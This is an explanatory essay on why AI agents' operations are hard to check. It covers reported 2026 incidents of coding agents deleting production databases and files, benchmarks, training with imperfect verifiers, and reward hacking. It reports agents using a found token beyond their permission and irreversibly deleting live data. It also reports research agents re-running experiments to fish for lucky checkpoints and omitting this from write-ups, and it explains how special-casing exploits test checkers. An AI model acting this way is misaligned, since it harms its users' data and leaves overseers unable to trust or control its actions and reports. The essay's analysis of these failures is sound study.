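Each programmer has their own copy of the repository, and the team shares another copy on a server. *Pushing* sends new commits to the server and moves the server's branch name to the latest one. Git normally refuses a push if the branch's current commit on the server isn't part of the new history, because the branch would then lose commits. A *force-push* moves the name anyway.

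Programmers have good reasons to do this. Suppose Ana has pushed commits A, B and C to a branch called `report`. B adds a feature and C corrects a typing mistake in B. Before anyone reviews the work, Ana asks an agent to combine the two. The agent replaces them with one commit, D, which holds the same files as C but links straight back to A. Since C isn't part of D's history, Git refuses an ordinary push, so the agent runs this:

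```
git push --force origin report
```

`origin` is the usual name for the server's copy. If only Ana uses the branch, this is the right command, and nobody loses anything.

Now suppose a colleague, Ben, has added a commit E to the same branch, with a day's work in it. The agent prepared D from Ana's copy, which doesn't contain E. It runs the same command, with these results:

```
                  before                after
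private branch    A ← B ← C             A ← D
shared branch     A ← B ← C ← E         A ← D
```

Ben's work has disappeared from the shared branch. In both cases Git prints a line ending in "(forced update)" and returns exit code 0, which programs use to report success. The two lines differ only in the identifier of the old commit.

Ben can probably repair this, but only if somebody notices that E is missing. E should still be on his computer, and servers usually keep commits that no branch leads to until a routine clean-up removes them.

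Git also has a safer option, `--force-with-lease`, which overwrites the server's branch only if it is still where Ana's copy last recorded it. Ana's copy last recorded C and the server is at E, so the push fails. But many code editors fetch updates from the server in the background. Once Ana's copy has recorded E, the same command succeeds and removes Ben's commit, even if neither Ana nor the agent has looked at it.

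### What a checker would have to know

A program can work out exactly which commits a force-push removes. If H(x) is the set of commits in the history of x, then

$$\text{removed} = H(\text{old}) \setminus H(\text{new})$$

On the private branch this gives B and C, and on the shared branch B, C and E. Git records an author for every commit, so a checker could reject any force-push that removes someone else's. That would have saved Ben's work, and a team might well want such a rule. It still wouldn't tell them whether a given force-push is right, as these four situations show:

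| Situation | Is the force-push right? |
| --- | --- |
| Only Ana has worked on the branch | Yes |
| Ben has added an experiment, and the team wants to keep it | No |
| Ben has added the same experiment, but the team agreed over lunch to drop it | Yes |
| The team agreed to drop it, but wants Ben to do so after saving some notes | No |

The command is the same in every situation, and the repository is identical in the last three. A rule about authors would reject the command in all three.

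Whether an operation is right depends on the action a, the state of the system s, the user's intent i and the agent's authority u, meaning what the agent has permission to do. A program can read the action and usually much of the state. Write R for "the action is right" and V for a checker that sees only a and s. If two people could want different things from the same system, then

$$R(a, s, i_1, u) \neq R(a, s, i_2, u) \;\Longrightarrow\; V(a, s) \text{ is wrong in at least one case}$$

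This holds because V has to give the same answer both times. A faster computer or a cleverer program wouldn't help, since the repository doesn't record what the team said over lunch. Proof checking doesn't have this problem, because once someone has stated a theorem in Lean, the statement and the proof contain everything the kernel needs.

People can supply the missing information by writing it down. Many companies require a written request for risky changes that gives the reason and the name of the person who approved it. Some individual tasks are also easy to specify. If the task is to remove a leaked password from a repository's history, a program can search every remaining commit for the password.

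Most requests depend on conditions that nobody would think to mention. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a branch also wants it to keep other people's work, leave the backups alone and not use a colleague's password. It is often feasible to check one of these conditions, but a general checker would have to cover all of them, for every system and every team.

### Three deletions in 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings. On 24 April, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, deleted the company's live database, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

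In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes an agent that was doing a routine task in the *staging environment*, a separate setup for trying out changes. The agent ran into login details that didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It found an access token, which works like a password, in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway one request, and nine seconds later the live data was gone.

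Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and the newest backup Crane could still restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full.

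When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This fits the facts, but a model produces such an explanation after the event, so it isn't strong evidence of what caused the action. The agent also cited a rule against irreversible Git commands "like push --force" unless the user asks for them. Deleting a volume isn't a Git command, so a program that enforced the rule as written would have allowed the request.

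In July, the live database of a personal website was given to Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure, as a disposable one. A developer had let Claude Opus 5 work directly on the live database, and the agent used Prisma. Until its latest version, Prisma needed a second, disposable database, called a *shadow database*, to plan such changes. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking, then replays all the past changes in it.

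On 28 July the agent ran a Prisma command that compares two versions of a database's structure, and it gave the live database's address as the shadow database's. Prisma dropped all 22 tables (AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*). It then began rebuilding them from an outdated list of changes that left out two of the tables. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the site lost its users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

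An incident in September with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, involved 48,218 files. A developer was using it to repair software that analyses stock-options data, and had told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The first ten of eleven repairs went well (InternetUA, *«Я щось зламав»*, 2026). The last one meant rebuilding a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing.

The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new one to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 Windows *junctions*, which look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the real project and deleted what it found there. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the script's log counted 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and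 48,218 were live.

The script also damaged the folder where Git kept the project's history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on a server. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. By the time the agent wrote, "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something," the script had finished. It had run for 103 seconds, deleting about 540 files a second.

The July and September accounts come from the developers' Reddit posts. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the September post is no longer online, and Antipov found no independent confirmation of how many files were lost. The April case is much better documented because Railway published an account.

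Reports like these can't show how often agents make such mistakes, since nobody counts the sessions in which nothing goes wrong. All three involve Anthropic models, but other companies' models make such mistakes too. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reports that an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro wiped a database while trying to reset an administrator's password.

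### Could a checker have caught them?

In the April and July cases, the software that carried out the deletion worked as designed. Railway received a valid token and a clear request to delete a volume. Prisma wiped the database that the agent had named as disposable. A checker that tested only whether each command had worked would have accepted both deletions.

In September, by contrast, the script had a bug, and the developer had said what must not change. A simple test could have caught the bug by creating a folder with one junction in it, running the script and checking that the files at the other end survived. It was also easy to check whether the originals had been left alone by comparing lists of the files before and after. But on the live project, that comparison would have failed only after the files were gone. A checker for an operation is much more useful if it can run before the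 action or on a copy.

People disagree about who was to blame. Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Madden, writing on Prisma's blog to promote a new version of the tool, calls such cases tool failures rather than agent failures. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway admits faults in the company's product but also blames the agent. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, and that this interpretation can drift.

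Madden is right that better tools would have prevented the July deletion, and Prisma's new version no longer uses a shadow database. Fixing tools works well against known dangers but less well against an agent that looks for another route, as the one at PocketOS did when it found the token.

### Side effects, delays and borrowed passwords

An operation can achieve its stated goal and still do harm elsewhere. In February 2026 the owner of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, let Claude Code run `terraform destroy`, a command that deletes everything on a list of cloud equipment. The list included the live database, its automatic snapshots and the surrounding servers, which put two and a half years of data at risk. Amazon's cloud division later restored a snapshot (AI Incident Database). To detect damage like this, a checker has to examine everything the command might affect, as well as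 what the user mentioned.

Other harm appears only later. In *claude code ate my repo*, a user noticed an unusually high number in an editor's sidebar. Git had stopped tracking 876 files, about 181,000 lines in total, and only seven files remained in the repository. The user traced this to an earlier commit. The untracked files were still on disk, so the project would have kept working, and a check right after that commit could easily have found nothing wrong. The loss would have mattered when someone else downloaded the repository or needed an old version.

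Whether a step is reversible can depend on details that are easy to miss. Until late April 2026, anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the API took effect immediately. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a volume through the API, and a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the deletion was permanent.

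Git has similar traps. *How I recovered code that Claude lost* describes a command that rewrites a repository's history and also runs Git's clean-up, which permanently deletes the old commits. The backup didn't help, and the author had to rebuild the files from Claude Code's session log.

An agent can also reach the right outcome by means it had no permission to use. Suppose the agent at PocketOS had guessed correctly, and its request had deleted only a staging volume and fixed the login problem. Crane would have found a working staging environment and probably been satisfied. But the agent would still have searched unrelated files for a token and used it for something nobody had approved. The token let it delete volumes, and Railway's servers could not detect that it lacked permission to do so.

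### How benchmarks make these tasks checkable

Developers still want to measure how well agents do this kind of work. Terminal-Bench is a widely used benchmark of tasks in a terminal, the text window where people type commands. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the four parts of each task: a written instruction, a container that holds the starting system, a set of tests and a reference solution that shows the task is possible. (A container is an isolated environment with its own files and programs.)

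For example, the instruction might be to repair a web server so that it shows a certain page. Every attempt starts from an identical broken server. When the agent has finished, the tests request the page and look at what comes back. If s₀ is the starting state, s_T the state at the end and G the set of states that pass the tests, then

$$\text{success} \iff s_T \in G, \qquad \text{starting from a fixed } s_0$$

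The benchmark supplies everything that a checker normally lacks. The container fixes the state, and the instruction and tests stand in for the user's intent. Authority is hardly an issue, because the system is disposable and belongs to nobody.

The best agents now pass most of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. On 1 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 87.64%, and GPT-6 Astra had 87.27% (Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026)). Version 3.0 has 74 harder tasks in seven fields. At its launch, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led with 34.4%, and Claude Fable 5 was less than half a task behind with 33.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 85.77% on version 2.1, so most of the drop probably comes from the harder tasks, though the agent software was also different.

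Other benchmarks adapt the method. In tau-bench, an agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline and has to follow the company's written policy. A language model plays the customer. At the end, a program compares the company's database with the one that correct handling would have produced. Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, so the right result is an unchanged database, which an agent that did nothing would also leave.

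Tau-bench also measures how often an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task. This matters for work that people repeat many times a day. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.9, the chance that eight attempts all succeed is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

AIOpsLab, a benchmark from Microsoft, covers site reliability, the work of keeping online services running. It introduces a fault into a group of connected services, and the agent must find or repair the fault. After a repair, the benchmark checks the health of the whole group, because an agent might fix one service and break another.

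AIOpsLab's approach catches some side effects, but an agent can reach a healthy final state by improper means. Two agents that leave identical systems get identical scores, even if one used its own account and the other used an administrator's password from a private file. A benchmark designer can plant such a password and fail any agent that uses it, but this catches only one shortcut, and the designer has to anticipate the others. The approach also misses harm that would appear a week later, because the container no longer exists by then.

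A benchmark score is also weak evidence of how an agent will do on tasks unlike those in the benchmark. *TerminalWorld* (2026), which presents a rival benchmark, argues that the tasks in existing ones often differ from developers' real work, so a high score may not mean that an agent is good at routine jobs. One likely difference is that benchmark tasks come with clearer instructions. An agent that can repair a server when told exactly what is wrong may still make bad choices when a user asks it to "clean up old branches".

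### Previews and trial runs

Since nobody can check every operation for correctness, people use partial checks. One is the *dry run*, in which a program lists what it would do without doing it. A dry run of the September script would have listed 55,550 files, more than seven times as many as the mirror held. Anyone who knew the rough size of the mirror could have stopped the script at that point.

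Railway's website collects proposed changes and shows them together before any are applied. Prisma's new version marks every planned operation that would destroy data. It also runs a small check before and after every operation. To add a column for phone numbers, for instance, it confirms that the column doesn't exist, adds it, and then confirms that it does. The first of these mechanical checks would stop many commands aimed at the wrong database, but neither tests whether the company should be storing phone numbers.

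Prisma also plans a service that tries out each migration (a change to the database's structure) on a copy of the live database. A trial can show that deleting a column causes no errors, but it will pass even if the accountants need that column once a year. Madden's promise that users will then know "with certainty whether a migration is safe to deploy" is therefore too strong.

A preview also shows the system only as it was when someone looked. If Ben pushes E after Ana has approved the preview, her approval no longer covers what the force-push will do. `--force-with-lease` was designed for this case, and it works as long as nothing updates Ana's copy in the meantime.

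Previews help only if somebody reads them, and people get tired of approving harmless commands. An AI reviewer could read them instead, but that would bring its own problems.

### Protected branches and narrow permissions

Services that host Git repositories let a team mark a branch as *protected*, and the server rejects every force-push to it. The rule is easy to apply and reliable, and it would have saved Ben's commit if `report` had been protected. But it would also block the force-push that the team agreed on over lunch, and it doesn't help with a branch that everyone considers private until a colleague starts using it.

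The server enforces this rule whatever the agent does, which is a big advantage over a written instruction. PocketOS had told its agent not to run destructive commands. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice and that the real limits have to be in the systems the agent uses. Warnings have the same weakness. Madden points out that some tools print the option for overriding a warning in the warning itself, and an agent trying to get its command to succeed will often add it. In one case, a request to change one field ended with 87 deleted tables.

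Permissions can limit an agent, as a protected branch does. Railway offered tokens limited to one project or one environment within it, but Crane's token covered the whole account. Crane says no warning of this appeared when the token was created, and Abdelwahab agrees that the process didn't make the choice clear. A token for staging alone should have kept the agent away from the live database. In the July case, a read-only database account would have stopped Prisma from deleting anything.

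Narrow permissions settle part of the question of authority in advance, but they are necessarily rough. A token that can delete volumes in staging can delete the one a colleague will use in tomorrow's demonstration. An agent whose job is to remove old volumes needs a permission that also lets it remove the wrong ones.

Permissions also fail when the agent can get a password that grants more access. Claude Code has a sandbox that limits which files its commands can touch, but Antipov notes that it doesn't work on Windows without a Linux layer. Madden admits that no database tool can stop an agent that has the database's password from connecting directly and running any command. It is safest if the agent never has the password and instead asks a separate service to make the change, since that service can apply its own checks.

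### Backups and the chance to undo

A backup helps after any kind of loss, even one that nobody foresaw, as long as the same mistake can't delete the backup too. At PocketOS, the backups that Crane could reach disappeared with the volume. At DataTalks.Club, the command deleted the automatic snapshots along with the database. In September, the only full history was inside the folder that the script was deleting. A copy on another service, under a password that the agent didn't have, would have survived all three incidents.

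Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to every deletion, however the request arrives. With that delay, Crane would have lost a few minutes instead of a weekend. The delay only helps if someone notices the mistake in time. People notice a missing live database quickly, but the 876 files that Git had stopped tracking could have gone unnoticed for months.

A rough calculation shows what the ability to undo does and doesn't achieve. If an agent performs n operations, a share q of them are wrong, and each wrong one costs L on average, then

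$$\text{expected damage} = n \, q \, L$$

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 deletions and one in 200 is wrong. If people can undo each mistake in ten minutes, fixing all five takes 50 minutes. If each mistake destroys a week's work, five weeks of work are lost. Backups and delays reduce L, but they don't change q or identify which five deletions were wrong.

Being able to undo mistakes is good enough for much everyday work. A team can let an agent tidy branches without checking each one if every deleted branch stays recoverable for a few months. This doesn't work for an agent that sends emails, pays invoices or publishes files. A company can hold an email for a minute before it goes out, but no backup can bring it back after that, so someone has to judge the message before it is sent.

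## How does a checker change what a model learns?

Every attempt at a Terminal-Bench task begins with the same starting system, and a program scores the result. Developers can use a set-up like this to train an agent as well as test it, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which reinforces the attempts that pass. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this method popular in 2025 with its R1 model. Any habit that helps the model pass becomes more common, including those the developers never intended.

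### How scores become changes to the model

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, divide one round of training into four steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
2. The checker scores each attempt, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The training program compares each score with the others in the group.
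4. It adjusts the model's internal numbers so that attempts with above-average scores become more likely and attempts with below-average scores become less likely.

The comparison gives each attempt a number called its *advantage*. For attempt i in a group of G attempts with scores r₁ to r_G, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two pass. The mean score is 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each pass has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each fail has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been about +2.65. Larger advantages tend to produce larger changes to the model, as *Learning on the Job* (2025) points out, so a rare success tends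 to change the model more than a common one.

If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so the training program adds a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing from that group. This wastes a lot of computing on hard problems, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts about 92% of the time.

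A model that never solves a problem gets no help from practising it. Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can make a rare right answer common but can't reliably create abilities the model lacked. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, however, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that after training on correct answers, a small mathematics model could solve a wider range of problems when it had several attempts at each. The two results may be compatible, because Rad and colleagues' theory covers one problem at a time, while practice on easier problems can help with harder ones.

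The same advantage normally applies to every word of an attempt, so if a passing solution contains a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour too. Over many groups this mostly averages out, because pointless detours also appear in attempts that fail. A trick that fools the checker doesn't average out, because it appears mainly in attempts that pass.

### Feedback from people and from learned graders

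Developers can also train a model on human preferences by asking people which of two answers is better. This works for essays and advice, which no program can mark, but it is slow. If one round of training uses 64 problems with 16 attempts at each, a person who spent five minutes on each of the 1,024 attempts would need about 85 hours, and a training run can have hundreds of rounds.

To save time, developers can train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, then use its predictions as scores. But this model learns whatever influences people's choices, which can include a confident tone or a neat layout. Tone and layout don't affect a unit test, which only runs the code. Developers can also ask a general language model to judge the answers, but its verdict can change with the order of the answers or the wording of the instructions.

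Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured what happens when a language model takes over from the tests. They trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, to write short Python programs. In some runs a judge model read each program and predicted whether it would pass its tests, and the training used those predictions as scores. Afterwards, the researchers ran the real tests on new problems:

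| Source of the training scores | Best score on the real tests |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 0.487 |
| Small judge model (4 billion parameters) | 0.704 |
| Larger judge model (30 billion parameters) | 0.871 |
| The tests themselves | 0.900 |

The larger judge came close, though the researchers trained only one model with each judge, so the exact differences are uncertain. These judges also had an unusually easy job, because they could see the tests and only had to work out what the code would do. A judge of essays also has to decide what makes an essay good.

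### Verifier's law

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei gave the name "verifier's law" to the idea that AI is easier to train on more verifiable tasks. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* breaks verifiability into five conditions, which proofs, code and operational tasks meet to very different degrees:

| Wei's condition | Proofs in Lean | Code with tests | Live repositories and servers |
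| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People agree on what a good solution is | Yes, once someone has stated the theorem | Mostly for behaviour, less for style | Often not, because it depends on what the user wants |
| A check takes seconds | Usually, though the largest proofs take hours | Usually | Sometimes, but some harm appears weeks later |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes | Only on copies |
| The score closely follows quality | Very closely | Fairly closely, with errors in both directions | Loosely, outside a benchmark |
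| The score ranks solutions from better to worse | No, Lean accepts or rejects | Partly, by the share of tests passed | Rarely |

Wei's example of a task that meets all five is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller hexagons of equal size. Every arrangement has a measurable size, so a program can keep improving on the best one so far. Google's AlphaEvolve system works on problems of this kind.

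Lean proofs fail the last condition, yet AI systems have become very good at writing them. Wei says developers can get around yes-or-no scores by averaging them over many problems. An average shows which of two models is better, but not which of two failed proofs came closer to being correct. A better explanation for the progress is that group comparison works well with yes-or-no scores as long as some attempts pass.

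Wei supports the law by pointing out that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved the ones it has faced so far. But Wei also notes that hard-to-check benchmarks tend not to become popular. This evidence therefore can't show how AI is doing on work that is hard to check.

The law also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify, and the first condition matters a lot. Checking two proposed factors of a 600-digit number takes one multiplication. But if a model simply guesses the factors, all its attempts will fail, all the advantages will be zero, and the model will learn nothing, even with a perfect checker.

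Andrej Karpathy's *Verifiability* gives a shorter list. A model can practise a task if someone can reset the task, if many attempts are practical, and if an automatic process can reward each one. Resetting isn't on Wei's list, but it matters a lot for operational tasks. Someone can reset a container with a broken server almost at once, whereas PocketOS needed outside help to recover its live database.

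Developers can train agents on copies of a system, but a copy of Ana's repository doesn't include Ben or what the team agreed over lunch. An agent trained there gets rewarded for leaving the branch in the right state. It gets no reward for asking Ben first unless the developers build that into the task. Karpathy thinks skills that nobody can reward automatically have to come from imitation or, "fingers crossed", from generalisation.

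Karpathy says that older, hand-written software automates what people can specify, while trained models automate what people can verify. The contrast is slightly too neat because a checker also needs a specification, but people no longer have to specify the method.

### When the checker makes mistakes

A checker that makes few mistakes can still approve a lot of wrong work. Suppose that only 1% of a model's attempts at a hard problem are right, and that the checker accepts all of those and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 right ones and 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so about half of what it accepts is wrong. If q is the share of attempts that are right and a is the share of wrong attempts that the checker accepts, then

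$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accept}) = \frac{a(1-q)}{a(1-q) + q}$$

On an easier problem, where half the attempts are right, only about 1% of what the same checker accepts is wrong. A test suite that works well in training can therefore become unreliable when developers move to harder problems. Rad and colleagues also expect tests to cover less of the required behaviour as problems get harder, which would lead the checker to accept a larger share of the wrong attempts.

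Someone who wants to use the accepted work has a serious problem if half of it is wrong. Training is more forgiving, because it compares how often each kind of attempt passes. In the example, a right attempt always passes and a wrong one passes once in a hundred tries, so right attempts still have much higher advantages on average. Rad and colleagues express this as

$$J = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})$$

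Here J is 0.99. According to their theory, a model improves whenever J is above zero, and the checker's errors mainly slow that improvement. If J is below zero, the model gets worse. The researchers tested this by training a small model to write Python with varying amounts of error in the scores. Its accuracy rose when J was above about zero and fell when J was lower.

That result is less reassuring if the errors follow a pattern. Suppose the 99 wrong attempts are all programs that always return an empty list, and the tests happen to miss this. These programs pass every time, as the right ones do, so training reinforces both equally. When several kinds of answer score equally well, Rad and colleagues' analysis predicts that the kind that was most common at the start will eventually take over. Here that would be the right programs, which start at 1% against 0.99%, but it would be the empty-list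 programs if they started at 2%.

The checker's 1% error rate on wrong work would also rise during training, possibly to nearly 100%, without any change to the checker. As training removes the attempts that fail, a growing share of the remaining wrong attempts return an empty list, which the checker always accepts. Developers who measured the error rate before training would overestimate how reliable the checker was at the end.

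### Experiments with wrong scores

Researchers have reached apparently opposite conclusions about how much wrong scores matter. Plesner and colleagues deliberately reversed every test result for randomly chosen groups of attempts, turning passes into fails and fails into passes. When each group had a 20% or lower chance of being reversed, the trained model scored within one percentage point of a model trained on correct results. The loss was about two points at 30%, and performance dropped substantially from 40% upward. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, and the true loss at 20% could be nearly three points.

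A short calculation explains why the model still learned. Reversing a group's scores changes the sign of each advantage, so the average advantage is

$$(1-p)\,A + p\,(-A) = (1-2p)\,A$$

At 20% this is 0.6A, which is weaker than the correct signal but still pushes the model in the right direction. It stops doing so only at 50%.

Zhu and Kang found much more damage. Earlier researchers had reported that models learn surprisingly well even when every answer in the key is wrong. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers in one of those keys were right. After they removed these, the trained model was 8–10% less accurate than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

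They also studied mistakes people had made naturally. In a sample of 600 exercises in turning questions into database queries, 372 (62%) contained errors. Five models trained on the original exercises were 5–12% less accurate than the same models trained on a corrected version.

The disagreement probably comes mainly from whether the errors repeat. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time the model met a problem, so a model misled once would usually get the right signal next time. They say that their controlled experiments don't cover persistent blind spots. A mistake in an answer key is repeated every time the model meets the problem. For a problem with a wrong key, the checker rejects every right answer and accepts a particular wrong one, so J is below zero if the model ever gives that answer. Training can make the model worse on those problems even when the average J over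 the whole dataset is well above zero.

The theory isn't settled even for random errors. Rad and colleagues predict that they only slow learning, but *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves that they lead to a strictly worse model. The paper proposes estimating the error rates and correcting for them, although a correction based on the average error rate can't identify which answers are wrong. Zhu and Kang tried a similar correction, along with other methods meant to improve training, on data in which half the answers were wrong. None did noticeably better than the basic method.

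Developers would therefore do better to look for repeated errors in the checker than to worry about an occasional crash. The tests for one SWE-bench problem, for example, required a function called `get_annotation`. In training, those tests would fail every correct solution that used another name and teach the model to guess at hidden requirements.

### Is AI better at work that a machine can check?

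Wei and Karpathy expect a "jagged" pattern, in which AI is much stronger at checkable tasks than at others. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think this has happened. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* describes "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

Part of their evidence comes from a July 2026 study by Peter Kirgis, Kapoor and others, summarised in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The team gave AI agents the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to spend. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both.

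The agents had managed all the engineering without human help, and some of their proposed directions impressed the reviewers. But they dropped promising ideas because of poor data and rarely changed course afterwards. When their own AI reviewers found faults, they added caveats instead of fixing the research. Both stopped with more than half of the budget for AI use unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The team also acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting predictions of explosive AI progress, and it recruited collaborators who disagreed. Those limits make the result tentative, but the faults in the agents' work were specific, and the team spent over a hundred hours tracing them in the logs.

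*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of a research task with a numerical score. Two models each got 3,000 hours on a graphics processor to invent a training method, and the results were compared with a recently published human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after adjusting for the fact that it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

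Both models also repeated almost identical experiments, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model that happened to score well. Fable 5 mentioned its repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out.

A program could score the results, so a missing checker can't be the whole explanation. Computing time matters too. A developer can score thousands of short Python programs in an afternoon, but would need 24,000 processor-hours for a single group of eight attempts at this research task. The score also comes only at the end, so it doesn't show which of the many decisions along the way were good.

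Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) provided broader evidence in METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real office tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

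These results are good evidence of a gap in late 2026, but they don't show that it is growing. To test that, someone would have to give the same open-ended tasks to several generations of models and compare their progress with progress on checkable tasks. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly, which should help.

### Other explanations, and signs of wider progress

Some results don't fit a simple division by checkability. The agents in the July study ignored a strict limit on the length of their papers, though a program can easily check length. Some checkable work is also simply hard. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own research work, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed about 75% of those that involved complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model.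 Verifier's law might lead one to expect the opposite, since engineers can run and time such code, while monitoring a training run takes some judgement.

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) offer another explanation, which is that AI lacks training data for mental abilities that affect people's behaviour but are hard to infer from it, such as noticing the limits of one's own knowledge. On this view, a model trained on millions of finished research papers gets very little data on how researchers decided to abandon an idea. Better checkers alone wouldn't supply that data. The explanation is compatible with Wei's, since a skill that is hard to observe is usually hard to reward too.

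There is also evidence that AI is improving at work that is harder to check. Owen and Bye describe recent progress as exceptionally fast and say that current models score far better on their task than models from a year earlier would have. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its agents were succeeding more often at increasingly complex research tasks and could now do some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, OpenAI describes these tasks as "well-defined" and says people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

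A verdict of "rejected" can hide steady improvement. In the research-reproduction task given to 12 models over three years, nearly every attempt failed until GPT-5. But scoring the attempts against a list of 14 requirements showed that models had been improving since GPT-3.5, years before any produced a correct result. The two rejected research papers may likewise be much better than anything an agent could have written in 2025, but a yes or no from the reviewers wouldn't show that.

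None of this shows that training on checkable tasks *caused* the wider progress. The same models also learned from more text, from human feedback and from graders that score answers against written criteria. As Bowkis and colleagues argued about writing, direct feedback may explain improvements that look like carry-over. A fairer test would give extra training on proofs and code to only one of two copies of the same model, then have experts judge both on open-ended work without knowing which was which. The training would be easy to scale up because a program can score it, but each comparison would take hours of an expert's time.

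## What happens when a model learns to satisfy the checker instead of doing the task?

A program that stores the expected outputs can pass every test and still fail on almost every other input. If a developer uses those tests to score a model's attempts, training rewards this trick, known as special-casing. It is a form of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well with a checker without doing the intended task.

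A model can also learn the wrong behavior without any trickery. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing system that developers rewarded for collecting a coin. It learned to run to the right instead, which looked like success as long as the coin was on the right.

### Why hard problems reward cheating most

Suppose that 1% of a model's attempts use special-casing and always pass, while the other 99% are honest. The effect of training then depends on how often the honest attempts pass. With a large group of attempts, the advantages (how far each score lies above or below the group's average) work out like this:

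| | Hard problem | Easy problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest attempts that pass | 5% | 95% |
| Average advantage of special-cased attempts | +3.98 | +0.23 |
| Average advantage of honest attempts | −0.04 | −0.002 |

Training reinforces a special-cased attempt about 17 times as strongly on the hard problem as on the easy one. An honest attempt that passes gets the same reward as a special-cased one. But most honest attempts at the hard problem fail, so their average reward is slightly below the overall average, and training makes them less common.

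*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how fast a behaviour spreads:

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar{A}$$

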